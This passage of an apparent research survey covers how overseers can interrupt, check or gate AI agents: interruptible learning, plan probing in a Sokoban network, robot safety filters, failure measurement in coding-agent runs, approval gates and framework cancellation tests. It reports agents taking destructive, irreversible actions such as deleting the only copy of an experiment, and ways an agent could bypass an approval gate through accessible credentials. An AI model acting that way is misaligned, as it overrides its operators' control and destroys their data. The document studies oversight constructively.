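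Some common learning methods have this property. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate towards r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward, s′ the next state and γ a discount on later rewards. Sarsa is similar but uses the action the agent actually took next instead of the best one. If an operator forced that action, Sarsa lowers its estimate for going outside, whereas Q-learning's update doesn't depend on the forced action. Sarsa also gains the property if the next action in its formula is drawn from the agent's own policy.

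The guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so θ_t must start below 1 and only approach it over time. This means the button must sometimes fail while the robot is learning. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible changes such as broken glasses and lost files. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can have the same property.

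### Dropping a course of action midway

A single step is too short to describe a course of action such as opening a door. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defined a longer unit, the option, which has three parts: a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy reaches for the handle, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops once the door is open. The agent then selects another option, and this selection is an identifiable moment of choice, much like the one in a belief-desire-intention agent.

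Sutton and colleagues also proved that an agent need not wait for that moment. Suppose a policy μ selects the options. Let Q^μ(s, o) be the expected reward from continuing option o in state s until it stops, and V^μ(s) the expected reward from choosing afresh with μ. The agent drops o whenever

Q^μ(s, o) < V^μ(s)

The expected reward from any starting state is then at least as high as before, and it is strictly higher from any state where such a switch has some chance of happening later in the run or immediately. If the agent switches only once and then returns to its old policy, its expected reward rises at the switch, and runs without a switch are unchanged. Allowing another switch raises the expected reward again for the same reason.

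In one illustration, an agent crossed an open space using options that each led to a landmark. It took 600 steps when it followed each option all the way to its landmark and 474 when it could drop an option early. The best possible route took 425.

The theorem requires that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, that μ select actions based on the current state, and that the agent know the true values for μ. If the agent has only estimates of those values, switching can make things worse. "Worth more" also refers only to the agent's own reward. If that reward measures only speed, letting a person through will rarely look like the better option.

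An agent can make this comparison at every step. In the extreme case, it follows an option for only one step before choosing again, so an overseer who approved "open the door" would have approved only the next movement.

### A plan that no module adopts

In both frameworks, a programmer can find where choices are made. Experiments on the puzzle game Sokoban show that a network can form a plan many moves long without being given a search program or a place to store plans. The player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network in these studies processes the board three times before each move and keeps its internal state from one move to the next. Training rewarded it for boxes on targets and for finished puzzles, with a small penalty for every step.

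Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a linear probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probe correctly predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead. The median solution to the easier training puzzles takes only 30 steps, so a 50-step forecast can cover a whole game.

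A good player could predict many of these pushes from the board. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same kind of probe only the board, and it did far worse than one that read the network's activations. The second probe was reading a route that the network had computed.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan can be read directly from the network's activations, without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each holding a value for every square of the grid, and 59 of these are what they call path channels. In a path channel for boxes moving right, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. Some path channels hold moves due within about ten steps, and others hold later ones, so the network can store two different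 pushes for a square that two boxes will cross at different times.

When the researchers cleared what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous move, the solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, and clearing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3 percent.

The network's weights show how it builds a plan. It first activates path channels on squares next to the boxes and the targets. On each pass, it extends these short segments by a square or so, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route mostly turns where it cannot continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it so that another can form. When two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses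 the other until only the stronger one remains.

In a puzzle with two equally good routes for a box, the activations showed both routes at the start, and within two moves one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This competition is the closest the network comes to adopting a plan, but it happens at every square and on every pass, so the network doesn't settle the whole route at any single moment.

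The studies disagree somewhat about whether to call this search. In 2024 the team found no rival plans held at the same time and suggested, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best. The later work did find rival plans, but a route tends to win because it connects a box to a target sooner, and the network doesn't appear to score each complete route.

### Editing the plan

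All three studies also changed the stored plan to see whether behaviour followed:

| Edit | How often behaviour changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Probe direction for a box's next push (2024) | 49% on average; 82.5% if any of three other directions counts |
| Probe direction for the player's next step (2024) | 7% on average; 21% if any of three other directions counts |
| Box path channels, set directly (2025) | 86% |
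| Channels that pass on the next action (2025) | 99.7% |
| Player sent by the longer of two routes (Bush and colleagues) | 90–99%, depending on the layer |
| Box sent by the longer of two routes (Bush and colleagues) | 56–81%, depending on the layer |

Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 28 to 34 percent of cases for one of the longer routes and 4 to 32 percent for the other. The edits that worked best were in the channels that pass on the next action, and they change only one move in the plan. To change the whole route, Bush and colleagues marked the squares on the shorter route as "never" at every step. They used specially built puzzles, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those from the standard levels.

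Repeating the edits probably mattered. When Taufeeque and colleagues imposed a poor plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. An agent would likely also replan if an overseer blocked one move, as when an import agent loses one command and reaches the file with another.

The network's movements can also show that its plan is unfinished. Early in a puzzle, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. At the start of these circles, the plan that the probe decoded was much less accurate than at matched moments elsewhere (51 against 68 percent on F1, a score that combines missed and false predictions), and it improved faster while the network circled. Making the network wait for six steps at the start of the puzzle removed about three quarters of the early circles. An overseer could conveniently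 check the plan during a circle, because no box has moved yet. But the decoded plan is less reliable while it is still improving, so the check might reject a push that the network was about to drop from its plan anyway.

These plans are easy to read partly because the network's internal grid lines up with the board. The path channels and the competition between them reappeared in four more networks trained the same way. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether agents in general learn to plan.

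### Half a second of committed motion

Many robot policies output a short plan as a list of numbers. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, an instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a chunk, which is a block of several future movements. The robot executes part of the chunk before the model uses a new image.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, worked with a model called π0.5, which outputs 50 movements at a time for a robot that makes 50 per second. In the usual set-up, the robot executes 25 of them and then pauses while the model computes the next chunk. The committed motion lasts

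25 × 0.02 s = 0.5 s

and a hand moving at half a metre per second covers 25 centimetres in that time. If someone slides a glass into its path just after the camera takes its picture, nothing in the remaining movements takes the glass into account.

To look again after every movement, a robot would need its model to finish in under 20 milliseconds. In these experiments, π0.5 took 76 milliseconds per chunk of movements, plus 10 to 20 for the network connection. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes computing within a single step as practically unattainable. Frequent new chunks can also conflict. If one goes over an obstacle and the next goes under it, a robot that switches midway has to jerk, and one that averages them may hit the obstacle.

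Real-time chunking, the method that Black and colleagues propose, removes the pause by computing the next chunk while the robot is still executing the old one. If the computation takes d steps, the first d movements of the new chunk will already be in the past when it is ready. The software therefore freezes these at their old values and has the model fill in the rest to fit, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a photograph. At the measured delay of about six steps, with a new computation every 25 steps, the new chunk of 50 would be made up as follows:

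- Movements 1 to 6 are frozen.
- Movements 7 to 25 can change, but the method pulls them towards the old plan, with less and less force.
- Movements 26 to 50 are new.

With real-time chunking, the robot no longer pauses, but it moves further on old information. If something happens just after one picture is taken, the next picture comes 25 steps later and the resulting chunk six steps after that. In those 31 steps, or 0.62 seconds, the robot travels 31 centimetres at the same speed. A robot that pauses would take slightly longer to react, about 0.68 seconds, but would cover only 25 centimetres because it stands still during the two computations in that time. Black and colleagues also added 200 milliseconds of delay to imitate a larger model or a distant server. With that delay, the distance under real-time chunking grows to 41 centimetres, while the pausing robot would still cover 25.

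Over 480 trials of tasks such as lighting a candle with a match and folding shirts, the method completed more work per unit of time than the alternatives at every delay, and the added delay did not slow it down. At the longer delays, two versions that averaged overlapping chunks shook the robot so badly that they triggered its protective stop.

The software around the network commits the robot to the frozen movements, like a harness that has already sent a command. New images can't change these movements, though a separate emergency stop can still cut them short. The old plan can also influence the movements that follow. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) warns that policies trained to continue from movements already committed may lean towards the old trajectory. *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (2026) reports that a policy trained to compute while it moves can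 choose quite different actions from the original policy, even when both learn from the same demonstrations. A developer who tested a robot with pauses for computing would therefore need to test it again without them.

### Why looking more often may not help

The obvious remedy is to execute fewer movements from each chunk. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with π0.5 on a robot arm that had to pick a red cube off a conveyor belt. It compared two versions of the model from different points in training. The less-trained version did best when it executed 5 movements per chunk (71 percent success), and the more-trained version did best with 15 (67 percent). The more-trained version barely moved at the start of each chunk. When it observed the scene again too soon, almost nothing had changed, so it repeated the same slow start without ever speeding up.

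At 10 movements per chunk, policies that paused to compute succeeded in 20 percent of trials, compared with 60 to 75 percent for those that computed while moving. Each setting had only 15 to 20 trials on the real robot, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

A robot could also decide when to look. Later movements in a chunk are less reliable because they depend on an older picture, and *When to Switch* (2026) describes several methods for executing only the part judged reliable. Li and colleagues tested one that cuts a chunk short when the model's candidate movements disagree, and it never beat the best fixed length. Candidates can disagree because several movements are equally good, even though a new picture would change nothing, and they can agree on a grasp just before the cube moves away. The model's uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to when new information would change its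 choice, and an overseer who used it to place checks would have the same problem.

Software can inspect all 50 movements in a chunk before the robot makes the first, and can stop or alter any of them. A person can't do this in half a second, though. Predicting what will happen to the glass also requires a model of the robot and its surroundings, because the chunk lists only joint positions.

### Checking whether a way out remains

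Safety filters use such a model to test each proposed movement just before the robot makes it, checking whether the robot could still stay safe afterward. A filter that blocked only movements that cause immediate harm would act too late because, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains, an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

To define this, let h(s) be a safety margin that is negative exactly in the states that count as failures, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the robot makes movement a in state s. The filter computes

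Q(s, a) = min { h(s), max_a′ Q(f(s, a), a′) }

Unlike the Q of Q-learning, this one measures safety. It is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it makes movement a and then does everything possible to stay safe. The rule is:

- If Q(s, a) ≥ ε, execute a.
- Otherwise, execute a safe movement instead.

The small number ε allows for errors in the model.

Suppose the robot's hand approaches the glass at half a metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2b = 0.25/4 metres, or 6.25 centimetres, to stop. Let the margin be the distance to the glass, and let ε be half a centimetre. At 8 centimetres, one more step at full speed brings the hand to 7, and braking from there leaves a gap of 0.75, which is more than ε, so the filter allows the step. At 7 centimetres, another step would bring the hand to 6, which is too close to stop, so the filter brakes even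 though no rule has been broken.

The rule uses only the current state and the proposed movement, so the filter works without a decision point, whether the policy chose its route fifty steps ago or drew the movement at random. The filter doesn't change the policy, which may keep proposing the same movement while the hand hovers in front of the glass, so it has to run for as long as the robot does.

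Some filters test only whether one particular fallback, such as braking, would still work. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such designs by the situations in which each leaves the policy alone. A filter whose only fallback is braking will tend to step in earlier than one that could also steer around the glass.

### Filters for learned robot policies

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) presents a filter that takes its safety rule in words, such as an instruction to avoid a certain object. One motive was that putting such a rule in a vision-language-action model's prompt can have little effect on its movements. A trained network estimates Q from the camera images, the rule and the proposed movement. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples several alternatives and picks the safe one closest to the original proposal.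 In simulated tasks of moving objects, wiping a table and stacking blocks, the filter reduced violations, and it partly generalized to rules it had not been trained on.

This filter could be too slow for a real robot because it reads images through the vision and language part of π0.5. According to Black and colleagues, the corresponding computation in an earlier model, π0, takes 46 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card. A robot making 50 movements per second completes two in that time. On similar hardware, the filter would judge some movements from an old picture too.

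Classical filters have a proof of safety, but it requires known physics and an exact list of failure states. A learned filter estimates both, so it loses the guarantee, and it also needs examples of failure. In *AnySafe* (2025), a real robot arm sweeps objects across a table and must avoid an outcome specified by an image. The system used 1,300 recorded runs to learn how the scene changes and labels on 300 runs to learn what counts as too similar to that image.

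Defining failure is often the hardest part. A hand touching a glass is easy to express as a distance, but Tabbara and colleagues list failures that are harder to express, such as spilling a liquid, making a stack unstable or putting something heavy on a fragile surface. They propose asking a model that reads images whether a scene shows a failure, and they tested eleven such models on scenes from 5,000 simulated runs. The test counted any disturbance of a protected object from its starting position as a violation, but a single image may not show that a cup has moved five centimetres.

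A filter protects only against the failures that someone has specified. If the robot's owner lists the glass but forgets the open laptop beside it, the filter may steer the hand away from the glass and into the laptop. The import agent's developer could have made a similar mistake by protecting the data file from deletion but not from a rewrite that leaves out 212 records.

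## How a long task is lost, at one step or over many

A safety filter checks a robot's movements one at a time, and most of the experiments so far also concern a single choice, such as an answer, a tool call or a push of a box. But a coding agent may take sixty steps to deal with one bug report, and it can fail without taking any step that looks wrong at the time. If one early step ruins the run, an overseer would want a check there, but if the agent's chances of success shrink a little at every step, there is no single right place for a check.

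In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart by restarting a coding agent hundreds of times from the middle of its failed runs.

### The chance of success after each step

Their measure is the prefix value, the probability that the agent succeeds at its task if it continues from a given point. A step is one action together with the environment's response, h_t is the prefix after step t, and B is the largest number of steps the agent may take:

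V(h_t) = Pr( success | h_t, with B − t steps left )

V(h_0) is the agent's success rate on the task before it has done anything. At the end of a run, V is 1 if the agent has succeeded and 0 if it has failed. The drop at step t is

Δ_t = V(h_(t−1)) − V(h_t)

When we add up the drops, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

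Σ_t Δ_t = V(h_0) − V(h_T)

A failed run ends at a value of 0, so its drops add up to its starting value, V(h_0). Dividing a drop by V(h_0) gives that step's share of the loss. The share is negative if the step improved the agent's chances.

Suppose the developer in the import case had asked for a repair of the import script, with a set of tests to decide whether it worked. Here are two invented runs in which the agent starts with an 80 percent chance and fails:

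| After step | Run A: value | Drop | Share of loss | Run B: value | Drop | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | | | 0.80 | | |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 6% | 0.65 | 0.15 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 6% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 6% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 19% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 31% | 0 | 0.20 | 25% |

In run A, the agent reads the script and the log, then decides at step 3 that the file's character encoding is at fault and starts searching for encoding settings. It edits the script at step 4 and submits a useless repair at step 5. In run B, it makes several mistakes, including skimming the log, testing its idea on an easy row, and overlooking a second cause. No step in run B accounts for more than a quarter of the loss.

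The decisive step is the one with the largest drop. Shen and colleagues call a failure a *cliff* if that step accounts for at least half the sum of all the drops, and an *erosion* otherwise, so run A barely qualifies as a cliff and run B is an erosion. The point of no return is the step from which the value stays below a threshold, which they set at 0.15. Neither invented run reaches that point before step 5. After the decisive step in run A, the agent would still succeed in three of ten continuations.

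These numbers measure an agent's chances of success, so they can miss a mistake the agent was already likely to make. The value before a step already reflects what the agent tends to do next. If the agent would write the wrong repair in 98 of 100 continuations, the value beforehand is at most 0.02, so writing it can lower the value by at most 0.02. Yet a developer who corrected that one step might save the run. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) calls a step decisive if replacing its action with a correct one, and letting the rest of the run go correctly too, would have turned failure into success. This definition would identify the wrong repair. It is closer to what an overseer wants to know, but someone has to imagine the correct continuation, whereas a researcher can measure a prefix value by running the agent.

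### Restarting an agent from the middle of a run

The main agent was the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B in a simple harness, with a limit of 100 steps. It worked on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports with tests for each repair. It attempted each task eight times and succeeded in 68 percent of attempts overall. It solved 77 tasks on every attempt and never solved 28.

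Shen and colleagues took failed runs only from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved two to six times. The agent has no chance of success to lose on a task it never solves, and on a task it nearly always solves, most continuations of a failed run succeed unless they start late in the run. The results therefore describe tasks that this agent solves only some of the time.

To restore a run, the researchers started a fresh copy of the software environment and repeated the recorded commands in order. After each command, they compared the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring differences such as timestamps. They discarded the run at the first difference they couldn't ignore. About a quarter of the runs failed this test, mostly because a command had printed something unpredictable, such as a random token. These agents had no network access, and a run that depended on a live website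 or a shared database would be harder to restore.

From each restored point, the agent received its own earlier messages with nothing added, the steps it had left, and a new random seed. The researchers ran eight continuations at every fifth step up to step 50 and at every tenth step after that, and tested each result. If the estimated success rates at two neighbouring points differed by at least 0.25, they sampled the steps in between. They aimed for 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. To certify a point of no return, they required 24 continuations that all failed, which puts the 95 percent upper limit on the true success rate at about 0.10.

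Each curve took 331 continuations on average, including about 55 used only to test other people's methods. That is practical for studying a finished run but not for supervising one in progress.

Even so, the curves are coarse. With eight continuations, an estimate near one half has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so many apparent drops are noise. The researchers fitted each curve with a line that never rises. This removes most false drops, but it also flattened two recoveries that were probably real. Only 13 of the 47 decisive steps ended up with at least 32 continuations on both sides. In simulations where the decisive step was known, the full procedure found it exactly 28 percent of the time and came within three steps 47 percent of the time.

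### Where the chances went

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model from the same family:

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on all tasks | 68% | 34% |
| Failed runs analysed | 47 | 60 |
| Cliffs | 17 | 20 |
| Erosions | 30 | 40 |
| Median position of the decisive step in the run | 28% | 27% |
| Median number of steps from there to the point of no return | 6 | 19 |
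| Continuations that ran out of steps | 31% | 58% |

In about two thirds of the failures, no single step accounted for half of the loss. When there was such a decisive step, it usually came early and looked harmless. In 35 of the main agent's 47 runs, it came at or before the first edit to the code. Only 6 percent of decisive steps were edits, while 81 percent were commands that only read something, which is barely above the 75 percent share of such commands among all steps.

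One of the cliffs involved a bug in how the plotting library Matplotlib spaces its subfigures. At step 5 the agent was reading the relevant part of the code, and 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6 it ran a file search because it assumed a different part of the library handled the spacing, and 0 of 32 succeeded. The search changed nothing on disk, but the assumption behind it ruined the run, and the agent followed that assumption for another fifty steps.

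In one case of erosion, on a task from the algebra library SymPy, 6 of 8 continuations from step 5 succeeded. The agent then came to think that a simplifying function was introducing the error. Its chances of success fell gradually over the next twenty steps or so as it pursued that idea, until the point of no return at step 28.

A cliff can be a small drop. In four of the 17 cliffs, the fitted value was 0.12 or less at the start, so the fall was from a small chance to none. The points of no return are also less secure than the word "certified" suggests. The definition requires every later value to stay low, but the sampling procedure certifies one step without checking all the later ones. In four runs, the published point of no return comes before the decisive step, which should be impossible if the run still had much chance of success to lose. In one of these runs, the point of no return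 is step 76, yet all eight continuations from step 96 succeeded.

The number of steps left also affects the result. A continuation from step 90 has only ten steps to find a better idea, and may fail just because it runs out. For ten of the main agent's runs, the researchers repeated the first round of sampling, giving each continuation the full 100 steps. The estimated decisive step stayed within three steps of its original position in six runs and moved later in the others that changed. With the smaller model, it moved later in all ten, so a run counted as lost may only have been short of steps.

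Unlike the main model, the smaller one also failed at the last step, when it submitted its work. Nine of its 20 cliffs came at that step. Many continuations still succeeded until then, so a check on the finished repair would have come in time for those runs. The best place for a check therefore depends on the agent as well as the task.

### Marking the first mistake by reading

The usual way to find out where a run went wrong is much cheaper. A person or a language model reads the record and marks the first mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, built a large collection of such labels from 2,518 runs in software engineering, general computer use and biological data analysis. Under their rules, a step is an error if it meets three conditions:

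- It is a decision that changes the state of the task, as opposed to passively reading something.
- It is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time.
- It leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Two annotators working independently agreed on which step came first with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Language models did much worse. The best of six found the exact step in 27 percent of failed software runs and 32 percent of failed computer-use runs. When answers within three steps counted as correct, the best scores rose to about half.

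Early mistakes seem to be the hardest to find. In *TrajAudit* (2026), a tool for diagnosing coding agents found 19 to 26 percent of the errors that occurred in the first fifth of a run, compared with 54 to 57 percent of those in the middle. An early error leaves few correct steps to compare it with, and the tool often picked a later step where the faulty plan became visible. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that gather evidence and write reports. The harmful step is often accepting a claim early, which the agent then reuses without checking it again.

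Rahman and colleagues found that 588 runs, 43 percent of all failures, failed with no single mistake to mark, while another 343 runs succeeded despite a marked mistake. They also found that in software tasks, a step was wrong 40 percent of the time after another wrong step, but only 3 percent of the time after a correct one. Some of that gap must come from hard tasks, which produce many wrong steps whether or not one causes the next. An agent that acknowledges a mistake hasn't necessarily recovered from it. After a first mistake, agents solved 76 percent of software tasks whether or not they had noticed it, and they solved 18 percent of computer-use tasks when they had noticed it and 16 percent when they hadn't.

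Shen and colleagues gave the same instructions to four OpenAI models and compared their labels with the measured curves. They included ten successful runs without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 and one person with a software background labelled 30 of the 47 failed runs and the same ten successful ones.

| Judge | Label before the decisive drop | At the drop | After it | After the point of no return | "No mistake" in a failed run | Successful runs flagged, of 10 |
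|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 13 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Human annotator | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 1 |

The four OpenAI models named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. The researchers ran at least 16 continuations from before and after each of 95 steps that these models had marked. The success rate did not fall at 64 of those steps, and it fell by 0.2 or more at only 4. In the Matplotlib run, three of the models marked step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis, and o3 marked a passing test at step 49. Results were similar for the smaller agent's runs, where 14 of 240 answers named the decisive step.

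This is good evidence that a first-mistake label rarely marks a large loss in the agent's chances, but weaker evidence that the judges were wrong about the mistakes. With 16 continuations on each side, noise can easily hide a real drop of ten points, and a mistake that the agent was almost certain to make causes hardly any drop. Judges also had instructions to ignore passive reads, and most decisive steps were reads, although a judge could still mark the thought that came with a read.

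Flagging a successful run isn't always an error either. Of the successful software runs that Rahman and colleagues collected, 44 percent contained a marked mistake, so GPT-5.5's rate of four in ten is about what one would expect. A rate of eight in ten does look excessive. Requiring the exact step is also a strict standard, since the measuring procedure itself recovered it only 28 percent of the time in simulation. A more lenient score is the share of the total loss that falls within one step of the label. On that score, the two GPT-6 judges captured 16 percent, compared with 4 percent for a randomly chosen step.

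Labels can be useful even if they don't show where a task was lost. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on their labels and used it to choose the best of several finished attempts at a task, which only required it to recognise a good run as a whole. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, the chosen attempts succeeded 90.2 percent of the time, compared with 81.8 percent for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified the gain was smaller, from 75.6 to 78.0 percent.

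### When starting again is worth it

An overseer who thinks a run is going badly can stop it and restart. This helps if a new run is more likely than the old one to succeed in the remaining steps. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which the new run's chance of success is at least 0.10 higher. Given enough continuations, an overseer could in principle recognise this point when the run reaches it, whereas nobody can identify the decisive step until the run is over.

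The researchers used the curves to estimate what different restart rules would achieve with the main agent:

| When to restart | Success on runs that had failed | Success on all runs of these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 44% |
| At the measured restart point | 29% | 57% |
| At the decisive step | 26% | 56% |
| At the point of no return | 20% | 53% |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 32% | 40% |
| At GPT-6 Astra's label | 32% | 37% |
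| At GPT-5.5's label | 16% | 36% |
| At OpenAI o3's label | 12% | 41% |
| Always after step 10 | 37% | 37% |

In the last column, measurement seems to help and labels seem to do harm because the calculation treats the two differently on successful runs. It assumes that the measured rules never interrupt a run that would have succeeded, but it counts every successful run the judges flagged against their rules. The assumption is untested, since the researchers built curves only for failed runs. On the failed runs alone, the two GPT-6 judges did slightly better than the measured restart point, and restarting everything after step 10 did best. The table mainly shows how much stopping good runs worsens the results.

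Shen and colleagues also ran real restarts. For each of the 30 runs with a restart point, they started the agent afresh eight times with the number of steps the old run had left. It succeeded in 39 percent of these attempts, compared with an estimated 26 percent if the old runs had continued.

Thirteen of the 30 restart points were at step 0, before the agent had done anything. Continuing from there is the same as starting afresh, so the difference that created those restart points can only have been chance. The published results for individual runs support this, with fresh attempts succeeding 26 percent of the time in those 13 cases, against an estimated 27 percent for continuing. In the other 17, the figures were 49 and 25 percent. Restarting therefore seems to help a good deal when a run has gone wrong, though some of the gap may be luck, because a restart point is more likely where the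 estimate for the old run happens to be too low.

A practical system has to guess the value from the record. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small language model to predict failure from the bug report and roughly the last eight steps of a run. They set its alarm to catch more failures, even though it would also stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. When the agent restarted from scratch after an alarm, its success rate barely changed, from 66.6 to 66.8 percent, because the new successes did little more than replace the ones the alarm had stopped.

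It rose to 71.8 percent when the new run could see the old run's code changes, but none of its reasoning, and choose whether to use them. Wang and colleagues had first tried passing on a written summary, but this tied the new run to the old one's faulty ideas. With a stricter alarm, set to stop only a tenth of the good runs, the same method gained 3 to 4 points across three models and used 21 to 37 percent more tokens. For the invented repair in run A, the method would mean handing over the edited script without the conclusion that the encoding was at fault.

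### Saving the task and preventing the edit

Prefix value measures whether the agent will complete its task, but an agent can complete its task while doing serious harm. In the original import case, the agent was asked for a diagnosis and gave the right one, so its prefix value would have ended at 1. Overwriting the file might even have raised the prefix value, because the successful import confirmed the cause.

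Rahman and colleagues found real cases of this kind. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Their audit found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, most often overwriting files, deleting data or destroying databases. Three quarters were irreversible, and more than half occurred at steps the annotators had labelled correct. Between 3 and 14 of the solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged the actions.

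The curve for q, the chance of an overwrite, would track harm instead, but rare harm takes many more continuations to measure. If the true chance were 3 percent, a set of eight continuations would contain no overwrites 78 percent of the time.

The difference between failure and harm matters for one of the most natural checks on a coding agent, a gate on its first edit. In the main agent's 47 failed runs, the published point of no return came before the first edit in 23 and at the same step in one more. So in about half of the failures, the agent would have had little chance of succeeding by the time it reached the gate. But it would not yet have changed any of the project's files, so the gate could still prevent a harmful edit.

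In run A, a gate would hold the edit at step 4, when the agent's chance of a working repair has already fallen to 0.30. If the developer only refuses the edit, the agent will probably propose another based on the same diagnosis. A fresh run would start at 0.80, if enough steps remain. The developer could also tell the agent that the encoding is fine. Shen and colleagues did not test corrections of this kind, so a point of no return shows only that the agent is unlikely to recover by itself.

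## Holding an action at the point where its effect lands

Software can hold an e-mail, a payment or a deletion just before it takes effect, no matter when the agent decided on it. A robot's safety filter also acts at this point, but it has only milliseconds to do so, while a tool call can usually wait until a person has read it.

### How a gate holds a tool call

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, describes an approval gate in steps:

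1. The model writes a tool call, and a rule in the harness marks it as needing approval.
2. The harness saves the whole call, including the tool's name, its arguments and the records it refers to.
3. The harness sends a request to whoever may approve such calls, and tells the agent that the call is waiting.
4. If the approver agrees, the harness executes the saved call. If not, it returns the refusal and the approver's reason to the agent.

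Saving the call matters because the model might write it slightly differently a second time. In this design, the agent can also work on other tasks while it waits, so a slow approver doesn't stop all its work. However, the agent may take other actions before the approver decides.

A gate is useless if the agent can perform the action without it. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that when people merged code by hand, the person who approved a merge usually held the login that carried it out. Now the agent's process may hold the login while a person reviews the change in another window, so the merge can go ahead without approval. Their design gives the login only to a small program called a commit adapter, which acts if four conditions hold:

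- The run passed through the required approval step on the path it actually took.
- The approver decided under the version of the rules that applied when the transaction began.
- The item is identical to the one approved. The adapter checks this with a hash, a short code computed from the item's contents.
- If the approval is reused from an earlier case, the two cases match and the earlier reviewer still has the authority to approve.

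If the import agent changed a line of a cleaning script after getting it approved, the hash would no longer match and the adapter would refuse to run the script. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by reconstructing such approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. The test shows that the records are feasible, but it did not compare the design with a working approval system. They also note that coding tools often run commands in places where the user's own credentials are accessible, which would let an agent bypass the adapter.

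### What operators expect from a stop button

Most developers don't write their own gates. They build agents on a framework, a ready-made harness that comes with functions for approval, cancellation and timeouts. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these functions really hold actions back. Khan counts an action as executed once the tool can no longer revoke it by itself, for example when it has handed over an e-mail for delivery. An operator would then expect four guarantees:

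- **Approval:** no gated action of the run executes between the pause and the decision.
- **Rejection:** a rejected action never executes.
- **Resumption:** each action executes at most once, even if the run stops and resumes.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** once the operator sees that the run has stopped, nothing more from it takes effect.

No framework guarantees all this in a formal specification. Khan infers it from function names and documentation. For example, LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole run pauses, not just one branch.

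The tests used small programs with no language model. Each program wrote a log entry when an action would have taken effect, so every test had a yes-or-no result.

| Framework | Parallel action executes during an approval pause | Finished action repeats after resuming | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
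| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no gate before the action | Not tested | Yes | Lands first, then the timeout is reported |

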